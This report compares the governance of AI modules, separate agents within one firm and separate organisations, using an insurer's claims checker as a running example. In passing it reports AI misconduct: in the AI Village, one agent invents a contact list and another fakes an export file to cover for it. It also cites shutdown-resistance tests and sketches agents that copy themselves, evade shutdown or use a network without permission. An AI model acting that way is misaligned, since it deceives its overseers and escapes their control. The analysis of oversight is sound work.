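# Modules within one AI system and roles divided between organisations: why they need different governance, and where to draw the boundaries

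## Where the distinction comes from and what it rests on

An AI system can divide its work into roles, so that one part plans, another acts and another checks the result. People can also divide the same work among separate AI agents, or among organisations that each have their own interests and legal duties. Within-agent specialisation divides functions among modules, which are parts of one agent controlled by the same designer and operator. An institution-level division of roles assigns them to parties that have separate authority and that a court, regulator or customer can hold to account separately. Governance here means the arrangements that determine who may act, who may stop an action and who is responsible for the outcome. A checking module and an outside auditor may do similar work, perhaps with the same software, but the auditor can refuse to sign, while the company that runs the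 module can rewrite it or switch it off.

### Models, agents and principals

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most models today learn their behaviour from data instead of being programmed line by line. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by a large international group of researchers, defines as the strengths of the connections in a neural network. An instance is one running copy of a model. A company can start thousands of instances from the same weights at once and give each a different task, which adds capacity without adding a different model. *AI Identity* (2026), a study of how to identify AI agents, treats two deployments of the same weights as one identity at the level of the model, even if they behave differently in context.

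A model on its own produces an answer and stops. It becomes part of an agent when engineers surround it with software, called the harness, that runs a loop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the loop: the agent receives a prompt, calls the model, carries out an action, observes the result and repeats. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, compares the model to a draught horse and the harness to the straps that tie the horse to a cart. Macedo says a harness must supply four things while the task runs: the loop, tools for perceiving and changing something outside the model, management of what the model has in view, and some control that works whether or not the model obeys. Anthropic, an AI company, applies the distinction to its own coding product: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." So a "checker" that an engineer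 adds to an agent may be a few lines of ordinary code in the harness, a second call to the same model, or a different model.

In law and economics, "agent" also has an older meaning, someone who acts for another party, called the principal. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) quotes the economist Stephen Ross's 1973 definition, in which an agent acts "for, on behalf of, or as representative for" the principal. One AI agent can have several principals at once. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith name Anthropic, the operators who build on its models and the end users as principals. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib write that a seemingly single agent is often a group of instances running on several models. They argue that the law must tie each AI action to some human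 principal before it can hold anyone accountable for harm.

A claims department shows how the terms fit together. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that an insurer's AI system handles 10,000 claims a day, 500 of which should be refused. The system wrongly pays 10% of those 500, so the insurer loses $100,000 a day on 50 bad payments of $2,000 each. The model reads the claims, the harness connects it to the policy records and the payment system, many instances work through the queue at once, and the insurer is the principal they act for. The insurer's managers would like a checker to catch some of the bad payments. They could add a checking module to the existing agent, set up a second agent, or hire an outside firm.

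### The argument from squirrels

Armesto and Kolb (2026) warned in *Coupled Control, Structured Memory, and Verifiable Action in Agentic AI* that within-agent and institution-level specialisation "should not be conflated". Both are executives at the software company Taller Technologies. They came to the subject through published findings on squirrel behaviour, which they turned into hypotheses that AI researchers could test. They ran no new animal experiments and proved no theorem.

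Squirrels interested Armesto and Kolb because one animal has to solve several problems together. It leaps to branches without being fully able to judge how much they will bend, finds nuts it buried days or weeks earlier, and hides new ones while possible thieves watch. Armesto and Kolb think that many AI agents fail when they face such demands in combination. An agent may write a plausible plan but fail to recover from a small disturbance, or pass a superficial check but miss what the user wanted.

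Armesto and Kolb limit the analogy with what they call an evidence ladder. The first step is an observation of animal behaviour. The second is the weakest claim about the underlying problem that the observation will support, and the third is a conjecture about AI design, which must imply a test that could prove it wrong. In field experiments with artificial branches, for example, fox squirrels chose where to leap from by trading the width of the gap against the flexibility of the branch, and they improved with practice on unfamiliar branches. Armesto and Kolb infer that the task requires estimating hidden mechanics and correcting errors quickly. They conjecture that an AI agent with fast local feedback and some ability to predict will cope better when hidden conditions change. They express high confidence in the behaviour but call the AI architecture "still hypothetical".

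That conjecture is the first of three main hypotheses, H1. H2 is that an agent should retrieve the right record faster, and confuse similar records less often, if it organises its memory for later action instead of keeping a flat archive. The evidence includes gray squirrels that recovered their own buried nuts more accurately than nearby nuts buried by others, and fox squirrels that, under some foraging conditions, grouped their stores by species of nut. H3 places checks inside the agent's working loop before, during and after an action, together with an estimate of what an onlooker could learn from the action. Gray squirrels space their stores farther apart when other squirrels can watch, and tend to turn their bodies away from the onlookers. Armesto and Kolb add that a checker can miss errors, raise false alarms or lead an agent to satisfy the check and neglect the real goal.

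All of this concerns the inside of one agent. So does the paper's formal model, in which the designer chooses the planner, the controller, the memory rules and the model of onlookers together, so as to minimise the expected total, over all steps of the task, of

task cost + *a* × delay cost + *b* × information-leak cost + *c* × repair cost,

where *a*, *b* and *c* set how heavily each burden counts. The agent must also pass its final check with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, *δ* being the failure rate that the designer tolerates, and must stay within a computing budget. Every part serves the same total. An outside auditor would have costs and aims of its own, say its fees and its reputation, and the formula has no term for them.

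### The conjecture about separate roles

In the paper's last claim, labelled C1, Armesto and Kolb conjecture that a system with divided roles may make fewer correlated errors (errors that several roles make on the same cases) when the roles differ in what they can see and in how hard their outputs are to verify. Such a system might have a proposer that searches widely, an executor that acts cautiously, a checker that enforces the specification and an adversary that looks for blind spots.

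Armesto and Kolb rank C1 below the other hypotheses because it does not start from an observation of its own. Their evidence table pairs five sets of squirrel findings with AI hypotheses, and none of the five leads to separate proposers and checkers. The closest thing to a second party in the squirrel studies is a rival that might steal the nuts, but it does not check another squirrel's work. Armesto and Kolb draw a more general lesson from the animals, that competent behaviour often involves different speeds, unequal information and different kinds of checking. They think this is enough to make role differentiation plausible, and they want researchers to judge C1 only by tests against undivided systems or systems in which every role has the same incentives.

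Their case for taking C1 seriously rests on governance. A module that plans, acts, remembers and judges its own work under a single incentive is hard to govern, and separating these roles can create chances for scrutiny and repair. But they add that different agents can still share a blind spot, collude, or pursue the same faulty measure of success. Measuring this danger requires testing directly for shared errors, which studies of squirrels can't do.

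Armesto and Kolb say that the squirrel evidence "strongly supports" within-agent specialisation and only weakly motivates institutional specialisation. The first claim is too strong by the standard of their own ladder, because the studies only support a claim about the demands that one animal meets. It is still a hypothesis that an AI agent with distinct modules would meet similar demands better than an undivided one, and they acknowledge that the undivided agent might do better.

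The word "institution" is also ambiguous. Armesto and Kolb's phrase "macro-organizational AI design" sounds as if it refers to companies and regulators, but the tests they propose for C1 vary things like whether roles share a memory or incentives, which a single firm could vary among its own agents. The earlier work they cite is just as mixed. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* treats one mind as a collection of simple parts, AI safety via debate sets AI systems to argue against each other, and work on verifiable claims covers how outsiders can scrutinise AI developers. For the insurer, "institution-level" could therefore mean a second agent in the same claims department or a separate audit firm. Only the audit firm could lose a client or be sued in its own right over what it signed, so modules, separate agents and separate organisations need three categories instead of two.

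The paper gives designers a rule for placing a role boundary, the line across which one role cannot freely see, alter or overrule another. They should base its placement on timescale, information access and verification burden. Timescale covers how quickly a role must act and how long its errors take to show or become irreversible. Information access is what the role can see, including what the designer deliberately keeps from it. Verification burden is the effort of establishing that an output is correct and defensible. Armesto and Kolb expect that splitting two roles that hardly differ in these respects may only add overhead and delay, but that a single undivided agent may be more fragile when the roles do differ.

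It is a sensible rule of thumb, but the paper does not specify how large a difference has to be, or what to do when the criteria point in different directions. All three criteria also describe the work and leave out the worker's legal position. The insurer might conclude from them that checking deserves its own role, but they give it no basis for deciding whether somebody else should hold that role.

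Armesto and Kolb name three findings that would weaken their thesis:

- Undivided systems might match or beat divided ones on tests that combine hidden changes, heavy memory load and hostile observers, with no more silent failures, the kind that nobody notices at the time.
- Structured memory might bring no measurable gain once researchers equalise the size of the models and the amount of text they can take in.
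- Role differentiation might fail to reduce correlated error, or might help only when the checker is unrealistically strong and impossible to game.

The possibility that the agents' errors are correlated is most relevant to the insurer. A second agent that approves the same 50 bad claims as the first saves the insurer nothing, even if managers have clearly separated its role.

### The software-delivery benchmark

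Armesto and Kolb outline an experiment for C1 that would vary how much the checker covers, whether roles share memory, what incentives they have and how much adversarial pressure they face. It would compare the divided system with a single agent and with a system whose roles all have the same incentives, and measure silent failures, correlated errors, and how much computing and repair each system needs. The authors report no results from such an experiment.

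They do report figures from their own product, which they present as early evidence for structured memory. The companion study, *Orchestrating Human-AI Software Delivery* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026), looked back at three projects to modernise old software for banking, accounting and mortgages. It compared a traditional way of working with four successive versions of Chiron, the company's platform for coordinating people and AI agents. In version 1, agents worked with local context only and had no lasting memory or integrated review. By version 4, the platform stored code and documents in labelled, linked chunks and retrieved them to suit the task. A human engineer, helped by a specialised review agent, also examined each agent's finished work before it went into the product.

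| Configuration | Point of counting | Issues per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional work | Final validation | 8.03 |
| Version 1 (the "baseline") | Final validation | 8.63 |
| Version 3 | Final validation | 4.19 |
| Version 4 | Before review | 4.29 |
| Version 4 | Final validation, after review | 2.09 |

The headline comparison shows the rate of issues falling from 8.63 to 4.29 to 2.09 per 100 tasks. The 8.63 comes from early use of agents; work without AI had a slightly lower rate of 8.03. The choice of baseline matters more than those two rates suggest, because the agents split the three projects into 5,850 tasks, while people had split them into 3,200. From traditional work to version 4, the rate of issues fell by 74%, but the number of issues fell by about 53%, from 257 to 122. Versions 1 and 4 have the same number of tasks, so comparing them avoids this problem.

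About two thirds of the fall from 8.63 to 2.09 happened before the review step, and several things had changed by then. The squirrel paper treats the 4.29 as the closest available estimate of what structured memory contributed. The companion study is rightly more careful. It says that models, prompts, workflow, review habits and the operators' skill may all have changed between versions, and that the data cannot assign the gains to any one component. Armesto and Kolb also compiled the figures after the fact, partly from practitioners' recollections, at the company where both are executives, and no outside auditor examined the results.

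The review step has somewhat better support. In version 3, which did not yet have it, 4.19 issues per 100 tasks reached final validation. Version 4 had a similar rate before review, 4.29, and review cut it by about 51%, to 2.09. This is decent evidence that a second look catches mistakes in software, though most engineers would already have expected that.

It is not evidence about role separation. The reviewer was a person and an agent working together, and the study has no comparison with the person alone, the agent alone, or the original agent checking its own work with the same memory and the same amount of time. The authors also did not measure whether the review agent tended to miss the mistakes that the coding agent tended to make. Because all three projects came from one organisation, the insurer could have learned little about hiring an outside firm even from a cleaner result. The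 insurer's managers need to know how many of the 50 bad payments a separate checker would stop that the existing agent, asked to look again, would not, and the benchmark provides no estimate of that number.

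## Modules, separate agents and separate organisations

The insurer's checker could be a module of the existing agent, a separate agent or a separate organisation. A separate agent usually has its own working memory and loop, but one firm may own it and all the agents it works with.

Six features distinguish these arrangements. Weights, memory and objectives are matters of engineering, while redesign, refusal and liability are matters of power.

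| Feature | Modules of one agent | Separate agents in one firm | Separate organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Usually | Often; the firm decides | Possibly, if both use the same vendor |
| Shared memory | Usually, unless the designer hides something | Only what the firm connects | Only what they agree to exchange |
| Shared objective | Yes, one for the whole agent | Instructions may differ, but the firm writes all of them | No, though a contract aligns some interests |
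| Who can redesign the part | The agent's designer and operator | The firm | The organisation that runs it |
| Who can refuse an instruction | No module; it can only reject cases as designed | An agent can decline, but the firm can overrule it | The organisation, within its contract and the law |
| Who is liable | The operator | The firm | Each organisation, for its own duties |

These are the usual arrangements, and the row on weights has the most exceptions. A designer can build one agent from several models, and two companies can rent the same model without knowing it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, expect organisations whose agents meet to draw on the same few commercial providers. Neither organisation can see that they share a provider unless an agreement requires them to disclose it. Different ownership is therefore weak evidence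 that two checkers will make different mistakes.

### Modules inside one agent

Programmers were debating modules long before AI agents were built from language models. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) asked where to divide a system into parts, using a small indexing program as the test case. The program takes in lines of text, makes every circular shift of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the shifts in alphabetical order. From "claims paid late" it makes "paid late claims" and "late claims paid".

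Most programmers would have followed the flowchart, with one module to read the lines, one to shift them, one to sort and one to print. Parnas proposed instead that each module should hide a design decision from the others, a criterion he called information hiding. Only one module would contain the details of how the computer stored the lines, and the rest would call it to get a particular character or word. If somebody changed the storage format, programmers would have to alter every module in the flowchart version but only one in Parnas's.

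Parnas treated a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram", meaning a programmer's share of the work. The two versions of the indexing program could be identical once assembled. He also wanted a tool that would merge the modules' code for speed, after which the boundary between them might no longer be visible in the finished program. Information hiding helps the people who maintain a system, but it doesn't protect one module from the system's owner, who can read and rewrite both modules.

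Psychologists and philosophers of mind use the word "module" more strictly. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), a summary of his 1983 book, Jerry Fodor pointed out that a mental process can be clever in two separate ways. It can draw inferences, and it can use whatever else the person knows and wants. Choosing a chess move involves both, but a blink involves neither. You blink when a friend jabs a finger towards your eye, even if you are sure the friend would never hurt you.

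Fodor argued that perception draws inferences but ignores much of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you have measured them. Fodor called this property informational encapsulation and compared a module to a special-purpose computer with a private database. Clarke (2021) notes that Fodor's original book called encapsulation "the essence" of modularity. Fodor also thought encapsulation helps animals survive, because those that let their expectations and wishes shape what they see are more likely to die.

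The insurer can get the same advantage. A checking module that never sees the planner's reasons for paying a claim can't be swayed by a fluent but mistaken argument. But Fodor applied encapsulation mainly to perception. He believed that higher thought works in the opposite way, by combining information from unrelated areas, and judging whether a claim is honest looks much more like thought. That judgement may depend on the weather that day, a claim on another policy or the wording of an exclusion. If the designer isolates the checker too much, it will miss such evidence. The insurer's encapsulation is also less durable, because an engineer can remove it in an afternoon, whereas in Fodor's account the architecture of the mind keeps it more or less permanently in place.

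In the prologue to *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) set out to build a mind from many small parts, "each mindless by itself". He called the parts agents, though in this report's terms they are modules. His example is a child's tower-building skill, Builder, which depends on simpler parts that find a block, grasp it and put it in place. Someone watching Builder from outside would think it knows how to make towers, but would find only switches that turn one another on and off if they looked inside. Minsky used "agency" for the view from outside and "agent" for the view from inside. A policyholder who receives a wrong decision likewise deals with the whole system, and has no reason to care which part failed.

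Minsky also described something close to a checking module. His "B-brain" observes only the "A-brain", which is connected to the outside world. B can detect that A is repeating itself and make it stop, even without any information about what A is working on. Minsky compared B to a management consultant and saw that it could get in the way. When A is adding up a long column of numbers, for example, B may mistake the repetition for a fault and interrupt. In the claims system, a B-brain might detect that the agent had approved one invoice three times, but not that the garage named on the invoice doesn't exist, because it observes only the agent.

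Parts of a mind can disagree, too. Minsky imagined a Wrecker that wants to smash the tower while Builder still wants to make it taller. He suggested that the simplest policy is to leave the decision to Wrecker, which had set Builder to work. According to the definitions from Minsky's book in MIT's *Glossary of Terms*, if subordinates quarrel for too long, the agent above them loses ground to its competitors and other agents take control. Whatever the outcome, the dispute stays inside one mind, and no part of it can appeal to an outsider.

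The insurer's cheapest option is a checker of this kind. Its engineers add a second call to the same model, with instructions to look for reasons to refuse each claim before the agent pays. The checker reads the same policy records as the agent and serves the same overall objective. It may well stop some of the 50 bad payments a day. If it also holds up valid claims and customers complain, the operator can relax the checker's instructions the same afternoon without anyone else's agreement.

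### Separate agents

Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology and AI researcher, argued in *Role Architectures* (2023) that AI systems should take on large tasks by playing separate roles. Some would propose plans, and others would evaluate them, carry them out and revise them as results came in. AI systems would help compare and explain the plans, but a person would choose among them.

Drexler starts from the difficulty of making a language model behave well in every situation. Millions of people may use a public chatbot, and some will try to provoke it. It is easier to make the same model behave well in one narrow role, with designated inputs and a limited set of actions. Drexler called this arrangement's tolerance of faults arguably its most crucial safety feature. Each proposal or action should carry limited stakes, and people should be able to review and revise a plan as it proceeds, so that models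 can be useful even if they only usually do roughly what people want.

Drexler answered the objection that a single capable model could do everything by saying that such a model could also design the architecture and fill all the roles. Similar roles "may necessitate no more than different prompts", and a cross-check requires computing time instead of a salary. This makes roles cheap to add, but a proposer and an evaluator may have the same weights, and so perhaps the same blind spots. Drexler also wanted each task to be a fresh episode, with persistent memory only where a task needed it, but many of today's agents carry memory from one task to the next.

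Designers can also separate the parts of agency. An agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, an ability to plan and some means of acting. A person has all four, but people already rely on outside sources for some of them. Someone who asks a chatbot how to handle a dispute with a landlord supplies the goal, the facts and the means to act, while the chatbot does the planning. The executor of a will supplies almost everything except the goal, which came from the person who died.

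For the insurer, managers could set the goal, policy records could supply the facts, a model could recommend a decision and ordinary payment software could move the money. None of these parts would be an agent by itself. Engineers could test and restrict each one separately, and the model that recommends payment would have no means of paying. It is unclear whether developers can build a very capable planner with no aims of its own. If they can't, its own aims might skew its plans, as commission skews a financial adviser's recommendations.

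Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that deliberate coordination between fully separate agents was still rare in mid-2026. Coding tools were an exception, since they start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. In customer-service systems, one agent more often passed a query and its whole context to a specialist, with only one of them active at a time. For governance purposes, such a system behaves much like a single agent with modules, though vendors may call it a multi-agent system.

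The insurer could separate its checker further by making it a second agent, built on another vendor's model, with its own memory and login and no access to the claims agent's reasoning. The payment system would release money only when both agents approved. The claims agent could not then override a refusal, but the head of operations still could, by rewriting the checker's instructions or switching it off.

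### Separate organisations

Long before AI, companies learned not to let one person both start and approve a payment. Reid and colleagues list this practice, called separation of duties, among the human practices that firms can extend to AI agents. In an insurance office, one employee might add a garage to the list of approved payees while another releases the money. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, and two people have a chance to catch an honest mistake.

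Separating duties between employees works partly because the accounting software withholds a permission from each employee and partly because each has a job and a reputation to lose. Only the permissions carry over to AI agents. A firm can deny its proposing agent the right to release money, but it can't deter the agent with dismissal or a lawsuit. Reid and colleagues point out that one flaw in an agent's specification can appear in every instance started from it, which doesn't happen in a workforce of people who think independently.

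Separation of duties usually operates inside one employer, which can merge the two jobs again when it likes. An independent audit puts some of the checking beyond the employer's reach. The auditor examines the records, forms an opinion and signs it in the audit firm's own name. This creates an accountability boundary, which shows who must hold the evidence and answer for the opinion. The client can dismiss the auditor but can't rewrite an opinion the auditor has already signed. The auditor's independence is still not complete, because the client generally pays the fee and can look for a more agreeable auditor next time. Professional rules therefore restrict other ties between auditor and client, and commonly prevent auditors from auditing accounts they prepared themselves.

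Suppose the insurer hires an outside firm to examine 200 paid claims a day. If the system refuses no valid claims, it makes 9,550 payments a day, of which 50 are bad, so the sample will contain about one bad payment on average. Finding it saves almost no money directly. But over 20 working days the firm would find about 21 bad payments if it recognised every one, enough for a rough estimate of how many are getting through. It could refuse to certify the insurer's controls until the insurer fixed the problem. The insurer might instead pay the firm to approve every claim in advance, at a much higher price. In either case the insurer would normally still be responsible to its own policyholders, whatever the contract let it recover from the firm.

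### From singular governance to open environments

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote their report for the Australian government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The report, dated 10 August 2026, sorts systems of agents into three tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents. The framework draws on published research and the industry consultations. It includes no experiment comparing the tiers, and each organisation chooses among the controls it describes.

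Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system and can change any of them. The arrangement is still singular when the organisation rents a model from a vendor, because Reid and colleagues count the two companies as jointly deploying one agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they negotiate or take from a mediator such as an online marketplace. In open environments, agents interact with strangers' agents over public infrastructure with no central authority, and an organisation should assume that any of those agents may be hostile.

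An organisation's tier depends on where it deploys its agents, not on how capable they are. Claims processing, for example, appears in all three tiers. An insurer that controls every agent in an internal pipeline has singular governance. Reid and colleagues place Allianz's Nemo, which resolves simple claims, among federated systems, where trusted customers accept the company's terms. Reid and colleagues treat a service that accepts documents from anybody as an open environment, because somebody else's agent may have written the documents. An insurer can therefore leave the singular tier without changing its software, because its customers have started to use agents.

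The framework examines four governance practices at each tier. Attribution establishes which agents and principals caused an outcome. Authorisation ensures that an agent has a mandate for what it does. Oversight keeps the agent's activity visible to people who can understand it and intervene. Evaluation establishes whether the system is fit for its purpose.

A firm that governs all its agents can attribute every action by logging it under an identifier for each instance and linking that identifier to a responsible person. It may still fail to find a culprit, since some harms result from many steps that were each reasonable. When a second organisation is involved, each holds only part of the record. The two need shared identifiers and a log that neither can secretly alter, and each should sign its own entries. A signature proves that the organisation vouched for its entries, but they may still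 be false.

In an open environment, nobody has the authority to issue identities to every agent, so an agent that cheats can return under a new name. Reid and colleagues give the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

Inside one firm, an agent without permission to make payments can send a request to one that has it, and the second agent may treat the request as already approved. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The firm can counter it by checking authority again at every sensitive step and by giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. It also needs to make sure that shutting down a supervising agent shuts down any agents it started.

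Mistakes are harder to undo across a boundary. Suppose a buyer authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realises during a negotiation lasting several days that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer could cancel an internal order, but here it has to use the marketplace's dispute process. For open environments, Reid and colleagues consider an agent that copies itself, acquires computing power and evades shutdown. They place this problem at the edge of what the deploying organisation can address, and no authority could order every copy to stop.

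**Oversight.** A firm with full control of its agents can still lose track of them, because they act faster than people can review and spread their reasoning over many records. The firm can cap each reviewer's workload and plant known errors in the queue to see how many the reviewers catch. Federated systems have the further problem that no single participant can see some patterns. A forged repair invoice sent to six insurers looks like one odd claim to each. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the interbank payments network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. In open environments, agents may gradually adopt forms of communication that people can't read, and nobody is responsible for preventing this.

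**Evaluation.** Agents that are safe individually can still fail when combined, so a firm needs to test the assembled system. Under singular governance, it can put every agent into a sealed test environment and see how they respond to corrupted messages and delays. It can't do that with another company's agents unless that company takes part in joint testing. Otherwise the firm has to test with imitations of those agents, and the results are only as good as its guesses about how the real ones work.

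No set of tests can prove that an unfamiliar agent lacks an ability if its owner has a reason to conceal it, though one example is enough to prove that the agent has it. The agents in an open environment also keep changing, so a system that passed its tests at launch may face quite different conditions six months later.

### Several agents inside one firm

A firm can give its agents different models, memories and instructions, so that their engineering features resemble those of separate organisations. In redesign, refusal and liability, they still resemble modules, because one party holds power over all of them. The AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage and described by Reid and colleagues, shows both resemblances. Its agents use models from several companies, and each has its own computer, email account and lasting memory, but they share a group chat and a file system.

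In mid-2025, four of the agents were organising an event when one of them, running OpenAI's o3 model, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked an agent running Claude Sonnet to look the list up. The second agent created an empty file whose name made it look like an export of the list, instead of reporting that there was no list. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Different weights and separate computers hadn't stopped the error from spreading through the shared files. The organisers could still remove an agent, and after months of similar trouble they banned o3 from the Village. An online marketplace can also ban another company's agent, but only from its own platform.

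The insurer could limit its own power to some extent. Reid and colleagues allow an "organisation" in their federated tier to be a division or even a team, if it has its own authority and interests. The insurer could thus give its claims and compliance departments separate agents with different targets, and forbid each department to alter the other's agent. The claims manager could then no longer loosen the checks at the end of a bad quarter, but the chief executive, to whom both departments report, still could. A customer who sued over a wrongly refused claim would also still be suing the insurer, whichever department's agent had made the mistake.

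## Cases that are hard to classify

Four kinds of system are hard to classify as modules, separate agents or separate organisations: a model that seems to argue with itself, an agent that copies itself, a group of agents that fail to stay separate, and an agent that a customer sends. It helps more to ask who could redesign each part, whether the part could refuse an instruction, and who would be responsible for its mistakes than to count the voices or copies, which doesn't settle any of these cases.

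### A reasoning model with several voices

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, mostly by rewarding correct answers. The resulting text often reads like a conversation, with questions, objections and changes of mind. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argued that this conversation helps the model to reason and is not just a style of writing.

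Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four ordinary models tuned to follow instructions attempted 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. One of the four, DeepSeek-V3, comes from the same base model as DeepSeek-R1, so those two make a fairly clean comparison. Another language model read the chains of thought and counted four behaviours: asking a question and answering it, shifting to a different perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them.

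Kim and colleagues found that, after adjusting for text length, the share of chains containing questions and answers was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3. The difference was 21 points for shifts of perspective and 19 for reconciliation. The gaps between QwQ-32B and its counterpart were even larger. Among the ordinary models, such internal dialogue was as rare in the large ones as in the small ones.

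Kim and colleagues also used the judge to try to identify the separate voices. When DeepSeek-R1 was rewriting a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, the judge found seven, including one that suggested new wordings and one that objected when a wording added something to the original meaning. To test the judge, the researchers gave it 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers followed the true numbers closely, and it assigned 82% of the text to the right person in debates with two speakers and 69% in debates with four. But the test can't establish that the seven voices exist outside the judge's reading, because a chain of thought may not have a true number of speakers as a human debate does.

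An experiment on a model's internals gives better evidence that the conversation matters. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, Kim and colleagues found an internal feature that activates on conversational expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". They tested the model on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model has to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

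All four conversational behaviours became more common as the feature grew stronger, but so did ordinary habits such as checking a result against the target. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, those habits account for between a fifth and a quarter of the gain. When they tried randomly chosen features, the conversational ones beat the others by only about four points. A conversational style in general therefore explains little of the doubling, most of which is specific to this one feature.

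Finally, they trained a small model on similar puzzles and rewarded only correct answers in the correct format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and it questioned and contradicted itself more often, although nothing rewarded it for doing so. In a further test, they first trained the model on worked solutions, written either as dialogues or as monologues. After 40 steps of reward training, the dialogue version solved about 38% of the puzzles and the monologue version 28%. In a second small model, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. In the first model, however, the version trained without worked solutions eventually caught up with the dialogue version.

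For governance, a model of this kind is still one agent, and its voices are less separate than modules. Each of Parnas's modules keeps some information hidden from the others, whereas each voice in a chain of thought can see everything the earlier voices wrote, and the same weights produce them all. The researchers could increase or reduce the disagreement by changing one number. An operator with the same access could do so too, and none of the voices could prevent it. If the insurer's agent writes "wait, this invoice is older than the accident", that is a useful check, but the insurer can't count it as a second signature.

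Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a chain of thought is a simulated group or one mind simulating a group. They note that some theories treat human thought itself as a conversation people have learned to hold internally. They also found that the voices in reasoning models varied more in extraversion and neuroticism, and less in conscientiousness, than those in ordinary models. Research on human teams associates a similar pattern of variation with good performance. If a second opinion is valuable because it comes from a different perspective, a model with seven perspectives might already provide several second opinions, even if a single organisation owns its weights.

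That is a good reason to expect better answers from such a model. It would be a reason to count the voices as independent checkers only if they made mistakes on different cases, which the study did not measure because it scored only the final answers.

### An agent that copies itself

Arbel and colleagues begin with a story set in 2030, in which a homeowner lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and sends cheap open-source agents to examine nearby access points. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that authorised the connection. The first agent and its copies could count as one AI actor, since they started out identical, or as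 eighteen, since each has its own task and memory.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which ties an AI system's act to a human principal, from thick identity, which tells AI agents apart by their stable, coherent goals. Thin identity is enough if the principal could have prevented the harm, but often nobody could have. They compare this to a shop employee who commits a murder that no manager ordered or foresaw. A law that punished only the employer would do little to deter the employee. They want the law to be able to deter an AI agent directly, for instance by taking away money it needs for its goals. This works only if the agent changes its behaviour in response to penalties, but the agent doesn't have to be conscious.

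The penalty must also reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world that blames Anna for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behaviour. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly take the blame while Betty carries on, so the law must punish both.

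Copies of an AI agent could resemble either pair of twins. Two copies with the same weights may compete if a user tells one to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book one to Copenhagen. A copy might also have what philosophers call an indexical goal, which the agent must achieve personally. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, in which models that already resisted being shut down resisted more often when told that no other copy of them existed. This suggests that the existence of copies affects how some models behave, but it doesn't provide a method for counting agents. Two copies can act alike while pursuing different goals, and researchers can't yet reliably read those goals from the weights.

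If the insurer's agent made seventeen copies of itself, the insurer would have eighteen agents by the count of Reid and colleagues, who treat each running instance as a distinct agent because each has its own context. That count is right for the engineers, who have to log and restrict every copy. But the insurer would have started all eighteen, could stop them all and would have to answer for what any of them did. Because of this common control, this would still be a case of several agents inside one firm, however many copies there were. The homeowner's case is harder because agents from other companies took part.

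Arbel and colleagues could reply that we can know who formally controls the copies without knowing what the copies will do. They propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The owner would register it publicly and give a managing agent a secret cryptographic key. The managing agent could then issue limited permissions, called tokens, to other agents. In the network story, one copy could have a token to inspect settings but not change them, and another a token to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check each token against the public registry. Anything an agent did with a valid token would be the A-corp's act, so the A-corp couldn't escape liability by blaming a copy.

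This would provide thin identity, because investigators could trace a token to the A-corp and then to its owner. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop by itself. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so a managing agent would have a strong reason to share its key only with agents whose goals matched its own. If it chose badly, the newcomers would spend the A-corp's money on other things until the A-corp went bankrupt. The A-corps that survived would tend to behave like single agents with coherent goals, and the law would never have to establish how many AI systems each one contained.

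This is a clever way to avoid the counting problem, but it is still only a proposal. It also relies partly on badly run A-corps going out of business, which may happen only after they have hurt somebody.

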